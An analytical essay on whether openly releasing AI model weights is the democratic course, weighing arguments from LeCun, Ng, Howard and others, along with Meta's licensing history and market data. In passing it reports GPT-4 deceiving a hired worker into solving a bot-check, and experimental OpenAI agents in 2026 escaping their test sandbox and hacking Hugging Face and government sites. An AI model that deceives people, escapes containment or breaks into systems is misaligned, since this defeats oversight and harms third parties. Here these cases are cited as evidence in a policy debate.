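# Open release as the democratic answer: the case made by Yann LeCun and open-source advocates

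## What did LeCun and Ng object to in the 2023 call for a pause?

Open release means publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot recall them. Such a model is called open-weight, though its licence often sets conditions on use. Open-source AI in the strict sense also requires free use and enough information about the code and training data for others to study and rebuild the model. People often call both kinds "open source". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and others use the model through the developer's service, as with ChatGPT.

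The computer scientist Yann LeCun and much of the open-source community argue that openly releasing AI is the democratic course because it keeps a few companies from owning the technology. LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2018 and was chief AI scientist at Meta in 2023. His argument for openness followed a dispute over whether to slow AI down, in which he was allied with Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who helped start the Google Brain research project and co-founded the online-course company Coursera.

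### The letter

The dispute began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner like LeCun; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had published the weights of an image generator.

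Much of the letter concerns safety, but its best-known passage is about authority. After asking whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away all the jobs and perhaps replace humanity, the letter says, "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." Its proposed remedy was much less democratic than this complaint, since it gave the public no direct say. Labs and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Elected governments would step in if the labs refused to stop, and would also set up new regulatory agencies.

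### Research, products and the cost of waiting

LeCun and Ng replied to the call for a pause in an online talk on 7 April 2023. By then, the Future of Life Institute had answered the most common objections in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), warning that its staff wrote the answers and that signatories might disagree.

LeCun first objected that a call to delay research smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He said slowing research would only reduce the knowledge that people could use to make the technology better and safer. He concluded that governments should regulate products that reach people, as they do with drugs, cars and aircraft, but not research and development, and he based the rest of his case on this distinction.

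The Future of Life Institute replied that the pause would apply only to training runs beyond GPT-4, which very few companies could carry out, and that other research and the use of every system already on the market would continue.

LeCun's rule also conflicts with his own description of OpenAI. Later in the talk, he said the company's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research, since OpenAI no longer revealed how its systems worked. If that is right, the letter's main target was product development, and an objection to regulating research does not apply to it. LeCun partly recognized this when he allowed that stopping product development "is a question" and said governments should step in where products offered to the public endanger safety. His remaining claim is that the state should act when a product reaches the public, not while a company is building it. His own examples weaken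 that claim, because drug regulators supervise human trials years before a medicine reaches a pharmacy.

Ng's first concern was that a pause would itself do harm. People were already using AI in education, health care and coaching, and a model better than GPT-4 would help all of them more. This is a fair point, and the letter offered little in response beyond the promise of an "AI summer" in which society enjoys the systems it already has. The Future of Life Institute added that pausing can build trust and so speed up progress later. Neither side estimated how much harm or benefit a six-month pause would bring.

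### Human-level AI as decades away

The most important objection was LeCun's view that AI was nowhere near human level in 2023, though he had no doubt that machines would match or surpass people in every domain "in the next few decades". He argued that we mistake fluency for intelligence. A language model learns from about a trillion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day about 22,000 years, yet it still understands the world only superficially. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but no company had a car that could drive itself everywhere, and no robot could clear the table and fill the dishwasher as any ten-year-old can. LeCun argued that more text and bigger models of the same type would not close the gap.

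LeCun therefore thought most discussion of how to make human-level AI safe was premature. He compared it to designing seat belts for a car that does not exist, or trying to make a jet engine safe before the aeroplane had been invented. He also doubted that people clever enough to build a superintelligent system would be too stupid to give it good objectives. He saw no reason why a machine would want to dominate anyone. He said the drive to dominate belongs to social species such as ours, and designers need not build it in.

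Ng questioned the use of a six-month pause if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any task, is 50 years away. In a letter to readers the following week, *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) repeated that six months in a "decades-long journey toward AGI" would do little good, and added that talk of runaway AI was a kind of hype.

The Future of Life Institute assumed the opposite, that AGI was possible "and sooner than many expected", though it granted that it might be wrong. It also gave reasons for worry that did not depend on AGI. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model built to find medicines could design biochemical weapons, and in OpenAI's own tests GPT-4 tricked a hired worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out. These examples are the better reply to the seat-belt comparison, because the letter was about the next models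 after GPT-4, and the technology behind those already existed.

The forecast has done badly in mathematics and software. By December 2026, AI had solved research problems that mathematicians had left open, and leading models often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. LeCun had said in the talk that such systems "can't really plan at all". At a later press event in Seoul, he described current AI as replaying what people already know, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, on the Korean news site iNews24). His physical examples have held up better. Humanoid robots have only begun trial work on factory lines, and LeCun still maintains that robots need an entirely new kind of AI before they can do things nobody has trained them to do.

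The forecast could still prove right, since "a few decades" leaves plenty of time, and Ng still stands by it. In The Batch (2025), his newsletter, he told an anxious 18-year-old that there would be plenty of work for people to do "for decades hence", and early in 2026 he still put AGI decades away, according to Briefly's *Andrew Ng says AGI is decades away*. But in April 2023 the forecast was used to make safety rules look premature and a six-month pause look trivial. That argument assumed that the decades before AGI would be fairly quiet, and they have not been. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, about 40 months after the letter, OpenAI's experimental agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of the closed environment meant to hold them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Six months is 1% of Ng's 50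 years but 15% of those 40 months. We don't know whether the labs would have used the time well, but the pause can no longer be dismissed just because six months is short.

### Whether anyone could stop, and when they should

Ng also thought the proposal was unworkable because labs and countries were competing too hard for it to be practical to ask them to slow down. He thought a law to pause AI would be even worse, calling it "terrible innovation policy" because governments would be holding back a technology they did not fully understand.

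The Future of Life Institute proposed measuring training runs by the computation they use, so that a pause could apply above some threshold. It believed that the leaders of the labs wanted a pause but felt pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. It also argued that six months was too short for any foreign rival to catch up.

Ng was right that the labs would not pause voluntarily. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, said six months later that he had never expected them to, because competition had become so intense, and that many executives had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped. Both sides therefore agreed on the obstacle. Ng took it as a reason to drop the idea, whereas the letter had provided for it by calling on governments to step in. His case against a government-imposed pause is weak. If officials understand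 AI too poorly to pause it, they will presumably struggle to judge AI products as well, and Ng had little objection to LeCun's wish that they do so. The measures Ng proposed (safety research, transparency, auditing and public money for basic research) overlap heavily with the letter's.

LeCun then compared AI to the printing press. The Catholic Church resisted the press because it believed printing would destroy society, and he said that in a sense it did. People read the Bible for themselves, the Protestant movement followed, and Europe had religious wars for a couple of hundred years. But printing also spread the Enlightenment, science and democracy. The Ottoman Empire stopped the press to protect religious orthodoxy and political power, and in his account it became an intellectual backwater. LeCun argued that AI would likewise amplify human intelligence, and he saw no reason to stop it.

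The comparison works better as an argument against banning the spread of AI than against the letter's proposal, which would have left every existing system in use. It also counts two centuries of war among the side effects, and people who lived through those wars might have wanted some preparation. The institute preferred the precedent of the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed at the 1975 Asilomar conference which ones to prohibit and how to do the rest safely. Ng accepted that Asilomar had been wise but rejected the parallel. Pathogens can escape from a laboratory, but he saw no realistic risk of AI escaping, because it would have to outwit billions of people.

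An audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun said that if a small-scale trial of a product revealed real harm, the company should stop deploying that product, but nobody should stop AI research. He gave the example of early cars, which had poor brakes and no seat belts, and said society added the protections as it learned. Ng also favoured controlled, gradual releases, and remarked that governments can always make companies shut down their servers.

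The two camps disagree most about the burden of proof. The letter wanted labs to hold off on building powerful systems until there was good reason to expect them to be beneficial, and it called for protocols that make them safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Developers would therefore have to prove safety before training, whereas LeCun put the burden on whoever can show an injury after deployment. His rule has worked well for cars, where the first accidents were small and engineers could learn from them. For it to work for AI, the first serious harm must also be small enough to learn from, and must happen in a trial that somebody is watching.

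### Who would own the best models

An audience member also asked whether the most advanced models would end up with the few companies that could afford the computing power. LeCun answered "No." Ng was only "a little bit" concerned, because building large language models looked like an extremely competitive business. He called Meta's recent release of its LLaMA model "a great thing".

LeCun expected AI to "get democratized actually fairly quickly". He conceded that training the largest model would still take enormous computing resources, but he expected a pyramid of smaller models below it, the simplest of which could run on modest hardware and perhaps on phones. He also thought rivals would soon match OpenAI, whose products rested largely on ideas that other laboratories had published, and that some of the new models would be more open than others.

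At this stage LeCun and Ng predicted open release, but neither said that companies ought to publish their weights or that a government should protect their right to do so. When LeCun called himself a strong proponent of open research, he was talking about scientists sharing their findings, and he expected competition to bring about open release. His warnings about control by a few companies came later. In April 2023 he attributed the worry about companies controlling AI for profit to Bengio. LeCun wanted control over such companies but did not consider the profit motive intrinsically bad.

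The talk does contain an answer to the letter's line about unelected tech leaders. In LeCun and Ng's account, researchers and companies choose what to build, governments regulate the resulting products, and the public chooses which to use. Each has some power, and competition limits what any one company can impose. But the public and its representatives have a say only after someone else has decided to build a product. The letter's four questions were about that earlier decision, which LeCun and Ng left to researchers and companies.

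### The slowdown proposals of 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging companies to slow the growth of frontier capability, meaning what the most capable models of the day can do. According to *AI: The Week AI Asked Itself to Slow Down, and Nobody Did* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic as employees, permanently, and the right to publish their findings. He also asked democracies to coordinate and wanted antitrust protection for labs that agreed to pace themselves together.

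Ng responded within days, saying on Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking them to gain publicity and shape regulation. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies get rules written that shut out their competitors. Ng had not made it in the April 2023 talk, but Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, traces it to December of that year, when he told a US Senate forum that large companies wanted rules to "pull up the ladder". He also put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century at about one in 10 million. The accusation fits Amodei's plan better than it would have fitted the 2023 letter, which a think tank wrote and which targeted the leading labs. Even so, Constantin found imitation rather than coordination behind the new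 wave of warnings, and a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

In October Ng told a podcast of *The Economist* that companies spending billions on closed models have a reason to hold back open ones, which anyone can download and use for free. *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, reported his remarks. He wanted strict laws against fake intimate images, which he considered a real harm. He saw the agents that broke into Hugging Face as an engineering problem, and thought AI would grow safer with each fault developers found, as commercial aviation had.

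LeCun, who had left Meta and founded AMI Labs, took the same line in an interview published on 1 October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He called Amodei "deluded". In quotations given by Constantin, he called the incidents "totally preventable" and said the agents had done exactly what their operators asked, in sandboxes (sealed testing environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed". That may well be correct as engineering, but it is harder to reconcile with what he and Ng said in 2023. An agent that breaks into another company's computers while following instructions doesn't need a drive to dominate, and Ng had set Asilomar aside because he saw no realistic problem of containment.

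The incidents are the most direct evidence against the rule about products and research. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models involved had not yet been released to the public. The harm to Hugging Face, and to government websites in Australia and the United States, came from development and testing. A regulator who waited for a product, or for a small trial of one, would have acted too late. LeCun could reply that ordinary computer-security law already covers such break-ins, and that better sandboxes are cheaper than a slowdown. He would then be either accepting that the state has a legitimate role inside the laboratory or trusting the labs to fix a weakness that he himself attributes to many of them lacking a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

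He was still not inclined to slow down when he spoke in Seoul on 12 October. In remarks reported by 박, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said current systems were not clever enough to control humanity. He said developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He expected progress to come gradually, in many fields, so no AI with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and take charge. He also said that, given proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building a jet aircraft. In 2023 he had used a comparison with jets to argue that it was too early to discuss how to make human-level AI safe.

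## Why would releasing model weights be the democratic course?

In April 2023 LeCun expected competition to spread AI without help from policy, but by October he feared regulation would stop it. He wrote on Twitter that rules against open-source AI would let a handful of American and Chinese companies take control of AI platforms, at great risk to democracy and cultural diversity. "This is what keeps me up at night," he added, in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. He wanted people to contribute to open platforms as they do to Wikipedia, so that the platforms would reflect the whole range of human knowledge and culture.

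He gave a fuller version in June 2026, in a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week in New York. Taken together, the posts and the speech amount to this argument:

1. AI assistants will soon stand between people and nearly all the digital information they use.
2. Every assistant is biased, because "there is no such thing as an unbiased AI system".
3. If a few companies own the assistants that everybody uses, those companies' biases will narrow culture, language and politics.
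4. A democracy therefore needs many different assistants, for the same reason that it needs a varied press.
5. Most countries lack the money or the specialists to build a leading model of their own.
6. Governments, companies and non-profits could take an open model and fine-tune it (train it a little further) to serve their own populations.
7. The owners of closed models will not supply enough variety themselves, and no law would make them. (This step is a reconstruction. LeCun calls open platforms "the only way" but does not explain why the alternatives would fail.)
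8. The world therefore needs capable open models, and governments should support them instead of restricting them.

The argument doesn't depend on a forecast about human-level AI or on anyone behaving badly. A company whose assistant answered questions for half the world would be a problem even if it meant well. The argument also appeals to people outside the United States and China. Delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed at the meeting that open models were the way for poorer countries to become more than consumers of AI.

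The owner of a closed model, or the owner's government, can take an assistant away even if customers can adjust its language, tone and values. This supports the reconstructed step about closed models, which such adjustments would otherwise make doubtful. In June 2026 the United States blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos 5. LeCun compared the decision to banning the printing press, as Kitson (2026) reports in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*. For a ministry or a newspaper in another country, the block is probably a better reason to want its own copy of a model than concerns about bias.

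A larger gap in the argument is that open weights make a variety of models possible, but people may still use only a few, just as a country can have a hundred newspapers while most people read only two.

LeCun also told the UN meeting that open AI would win in any case. Internet companies of the late 1990s bought proprietary servers and software from firms such as Sun Microsystems, and within a few years cheap hardware running open-source software had replaced them. He expected the same in AI because investors were subsidizing closed models. A heavy user who paid OpenAI $200 a month cost about $15,000 a month to serve. Yet he worries about the future of open AI even though he called it "inevitable". These positions are consistent only if the law is the one thing that could stop it, which may be why he spends so much time attacking regulation.

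### Who should decide what gets built?

Someone can want companies to publish their models and also want the public to decide which models companies build. LeCun supports the first but not the second, since he opposes any regulation of research and development. Other advocates of openness take a range of positions.

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets for training AI, called for far more public control than LeCun did. A week after the pause letter, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in LAION's *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, asked governments to fund an international supercomputing centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would have at least 100,000 AI chips and produce open-source models. Elected institutions would oversee it, and dangerous work would take place in laboratories with graded security levels, as in biology.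 Schuhmann and colleagues wanted voters' representatives to have a say in how AI is built, but they opposed a slowdown, arguing that companies and states would continue in secret while public researchers fell behind. The proposal gained little support. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) records 3,627 signatures and lists the petition as never submitted.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, more thoroughly rejected collective control over building models. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to a proposal to set and enforce safety standards for the most capable models, possibly through licences. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model impossible to misuse, any more than they can a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the model from the public and allow access only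 through a restricted service. But people inside the company would still have the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they will too, and everyone else who wants power will try to join them, steal the weights or spend about $100 million training a rival. Howard also argued that the licensing board, which he called undemocratic, might become the most powerful body in the world.

He proposed asking instead what would happen "if everyone got access to the full power of AI", as Enlightenment thinkers had asked about education and the vote. The state would regulate uses of AI, require people to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and secure dangerous equipment such as DNA printers.

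Howard's essay is more persuasive than LeCun's posts on one point, because he takes seriously the possibility that AI will be catastrophically powerful and argues that control would then be worse. But universal access would also be more dangerous if AI were that powerful. Howard replied that most people are not malicious and that defenders would have the same tools as attackers. Having the same tools may be enough for defence in some fields and not in others. He also argued that developing a model cannot do harm, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke out during testing in July 2026, so his argument holds only if "use" includes what a developer does with an unreleased model, and then regulating use means regulating part of development.

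Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, published the much more limited *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023. Its signatories wrote that openness was "an antidote, not a poison", and that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power. They objected to the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm. They did not object to a public decision about what to build, so a supporter of the six-month pause could also have signed. They acknowledged that they had different views on how developers should release open models. The 1,821 listed signatories include LeCun, Ng and several well-known critics of the AI industry.

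Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also argued only for openness. In his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024, he argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He assumed that companies would keep building more capable systems. He acknowledged that openness served Meta's interests, since Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's platform as it had depended on Apple's. Support for openness based on business reasons lasts only as long as those reasons do, and Meta has since released closed models of its own.

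### Training a model together

LeCun now accepts that publishing weights is not enough. "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process," he writes on the website of the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*. The AI Alliance is a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organizations, formed in 2023 when LeCun was still at Meta. According to the AI Alliance (2026), it launched Tapestry on 8 April 2026, with LeCun as chief science advisor, to let institutions in different countries train one large open model together.

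The method is federated training, in which participants exchange updates to the model's weights and keep their data. Suppose a Moroccan library, a Vietnamese university and a Swiss hospital group start with the same model, in which one weight is 0.50. Each trains its copy on its own documents, and the weight becomes 0.56 in the library's copy, 0.47 in the university's and 0.53 in the hospitals'. They send these numbers to a central server, which in the simplest version averages them and sends back 0.52. The same happens to every other weight, often billions of them, and the process repeats many times. The shared model learns from all three collections without any document leaving its owner. Each institution can then fine-tune a version that it alone controls.

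On 1 September the alliance announced its first results. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. When a site lost its connection, the others carried on. But when the researchers halved the number of exchanges and kept the total training the same, the result was about a third worse, so sites have to exchange weights often. Unequal hardware was also a problem, because the Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first, and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. If that pattern persists, the poorest participants, whom the project is supposed to include, will influence the shared model least.

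Further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. This is the most awkward finding for LeCun's argument, which depends on local groups being able to give an assistant their own outlook. It comes from one early test of one method, and another method may work better. The alliance has made the problem a priority for its next round.

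Tapestry has therefore shown that the exchange works on a small scale. The alliance planned to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. A frontier-scale attempt would come in summer 2027 at the earliest, if the alliance could find the computing power, data and money. LeCun told the UN meeting that he hoped the project would be in production by early 2027.

### The letter of July 2026

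The argument for openness gained its most powerful supporters in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). One option was to sanction Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

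On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations replied with an open letter, chipmaker Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google were not among them but signed over the following weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories.

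Open-source advocates argued that open models let businesses and universities build on advanced AI cheaply, keep its gains from ending up "in a few hands", and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought closed models also carry risks, because outsiders cannot see them fail, and said defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, as well as shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as a normal technique.

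The letter makes LeCun's argument with most of the politics removed. It does not use the word "democracy". It argues for freeing customers from dependence on a few suppliers and for protecting the independence of the United States, whereas LeCun was partly afraid of American companies.

Many signatories would also profit. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed. Amazon, which signed later, sells open models through its Bedrock cloud service, as The State of AI points out, and hundreds of smaller firms would like to pay less for AI. Profit is a harder explanation to apply to OpenAI and Google, which Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, had named among the companies with most to gain from a crackdown. But signing required little of them, because the letter committed nobody to publish anything. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate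 Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, objects that the industry's open and safety-minded camps are heading for the same future.

### Regulatory capture

LeCun has long suspected the other side's motives. In the posts of October 2023 he told Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, that their "fear-mongering" gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists. He accused the heads of rival laboratories, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, of seeking rules that favoured them under the guise of safety. After Anthropic reported in November 2025 that AI had carried out a cyberattack with almost no human oversight, Senator Chris Murphy called for regulation. LeCun replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025).

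LeCun made his strongest accusation on 22 November 2026, in response to a video of Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. He wrote that Amodei had exaggerated the risks of AI ever since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to get open models banned and keep control for himself. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, also quotes him calling the effective altruism movement a "messianic cult" that "basically owns Anthropic".

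LeCun has a point about GPT-2. OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, at first published only a reduced version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news. Cornell researchers later rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for a version half the size, according to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. But OpenAI published the full model before the end of 2019, which would be odd if it were campaigning to make open models illegal.

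Amodei had already answered the accusation in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban on American firms using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition, he said, but would not stop criminals or the Chinese army. He asked instead for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

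LeCun's post misstates what Anthropic has publicly asked for. A better version of his charge is that applying the same tests to open and closed models would burden open ones more. If testers miss a danger in a closed model, its developer can add filters, monitor use or switch the model off. The developer of an open model can do none of this once the weights are out, and would have to show in advance that the model stays safe after strangers have modified it. That may be impossible for the most capable models, in which case the test would amount to a ban. Masnick (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, arguing in the full headline that the company just wants to ban everything that makes these models good.

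Whether such a test would be fair depends on how dangerous the models are. LeCun told the UN meeting that a recipe for a biological weapon is fairly easy to get and that building the weapon is the hard part. He added that a system that finds security flaws can also help fix them. Amodei worries that capable models could let people quickly turn a virus into a weapon that would take years to defend against, and he wants tests to settle the matter.

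LeCun argues that governments should regulate products that reach the public but not research. This rule seems to support the tests, because a model that anyone can download has reached the public, and regulators examine drugs and aircraft, two of his examples, before anyone may sell them. To avoid this conclusion, LeCun would have to say that published weights are research and not a product, even when a company the size of Meta releases them for businesses to build on.

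## Have open releases kept AI out of a few companies' hands?

When LeCun made his case for openness, he worked for Meta, the company doing the most to put it into practice. From 2023 to 2025, Meta was the best-known American publisher of open-weight language models. Its releases spread quickly, but nobody outside the company had any say in whether it would release more.

### Meta's changes of course

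Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 under a licence that barred commercial use, and at first gave the weights only to researchers whose requests it approved case by case. About a week later someone posted the weights online for anybody to download. So when Ng called the release "a great thing" that April, most people who had the model had got it through the leak.

Llama 2 followed on 18 July 2023, and this time Meta wanted businesses to use it. They could do so free of charge unless they had more than 700 million monthly users, a limit that affected only the largest technology companies. The licence also forbade using the model's outputs to improve other language models. Meta relaxed the rule on outputs with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, on condition that the name of any model trained on them began with "Llama". The largest version had 405 billion parameters, or weights. It reached a score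 that the best closed model had reached only 71 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Meta then pulled back from open release. Llama 4, released on 5 April 2025, disappointed many developers, and its licence excluded people and companies based in the European Union. Meta postponed the largest version. On 30 July, a year after his essay in favour of open source, Zuckerberg cited safety when he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta was also spending heavily to rebuild its AI division under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and a company that hopes to recoup such spending has less reason to give its models away.

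LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. In November he had announced a company to build AI that understands the physical world, remembers and plans, which he did not expect language models to do. By then Meta was concentrating on language models and had put LeCun under Wang in a reorganization. He gave a scientific reason for leaving, so his departure was not a protest against Meta's retreat from openness.

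Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. It partly returned to open release in August, when it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with few conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without deciding whether to publish its weights, but still planned to publish those of version 1.2. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two stronger models on 12 October that customers can reach only through Meta's own services.

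Three days later Meta published the weights of version 1.2, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). By then it had already replaced that version twice. Wang said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). But Zuckerberg had recently suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

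The new licence is also stricter than Apache 2.0. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, lists its conditions in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). A company whose total revenue exceeds $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta before deploying the model in products. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a list of permitted uses. The same terms cover the model's outputs and any model derived from it. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst offenders. If he is right, small users have little to fear, but they depend on Meta choosing not to enforce the terms against them.

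In under four years, Meta began releasing its models openly, stopped, and partly resumed, each time for its own reasons. Anyone who downloaded Llama 3.1 still has it. But models improve so quickly that an old one soon loses much of its value, and only the developer can decide whether to publish the next. Whether that control matters depends on how many other developers publish good models, and by 2026 quite a few did.

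### How close the open models are

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index it uses to measure this, which combines many tests of ability. That is about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of three months, so the gap had not been closing.

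Raschka, whose measurements run up to December, counted how many days before each open release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on another combined index. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but no open model had beaten its score by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Meta's Llama 3.1 had a shorter lag in 2024 than most of the leading open models since.

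These figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka points out that a laboratory may have reached the same scores months earlier with an unreleased model. The gap is also wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind. A British government institute had put that gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

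For most users, independence is well worth a four-month delay. With an open model, a school or a newspaper can do in September what only a closed model could do in May. LeCun was also right when he predicted in 2023 that smaller models would let the technology run on modest hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. A four-month delay matters much more to a company competing to build the most powerful system, especially if it can use its best model to develop the next.

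### What people use and what they pay

Good, cheap open models did not at first take many customers from closed ones. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models and handles just under 1% of the market. Their data covered May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens (pieces of text roughly a word long) and took over 95% of the revenue, although they cost six times as much on average. Open models started at about 90% of the performance of closed ones and usually caught up within 13 weeks, down from 27 weeks a year earlier, according to Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*

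Nagle and Yue then looked for customers using a closed model that cost more than an open one and did worse on the tests. If all of them had switched, average prices would have fallen by over 70%. Extrapolating to the whole market gives a saving of about $24.8 billion in 2025, but this figure is rough, because it is based on a small and unusual group of customers and ignores the cost of switching. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source. But the bias in the sample makes the main result stronger, because developers go to OpenRouter to compare models and should be more willing than most to try an open one. Eastwood reports that companies stay with closed models partly because they have built their systems around them and partly because they wrongly fear that an open model makes their data public.

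A year later, in August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were open, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). This was a large shift toward open models among developers who choose a model by price and quality. The figures don't cover people who use ChatGPT or another chatbot directly, which is how most of the public uses AI.

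The best open models have also become less of a bargain. On 1 September, Mozilla put the leading open model three points behind the leading closed one, at 60% of the price. In August, DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output. Its customers had a remedy that OpenAI's customers lack, since any other company may host DeepSeek's weights and charge less.

### Who makes the open models

If open models replaced three American suppliers with two Chinese ones, LeCun would not have got what he wanted, because in 2023 he feared that a handful of companies in the United States and China would control AI.

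Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) provide the most thorough evidence in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted one download per user per day, and for most comparisons they ignored models more than a year old because outdated software keeps downloading those automatically. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face, which gave them records that outsiders don't have.

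Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads of open models. By 2025 their share was marginal. The share for companies of all kinds fell from about 70% to 37%, while the share for individuals with no affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Some of those individuals only repackage other people's models, for example by compressing them to fit on a laptop. But even when the researchers credited each adapted model to whoever made the original, the share for developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half.

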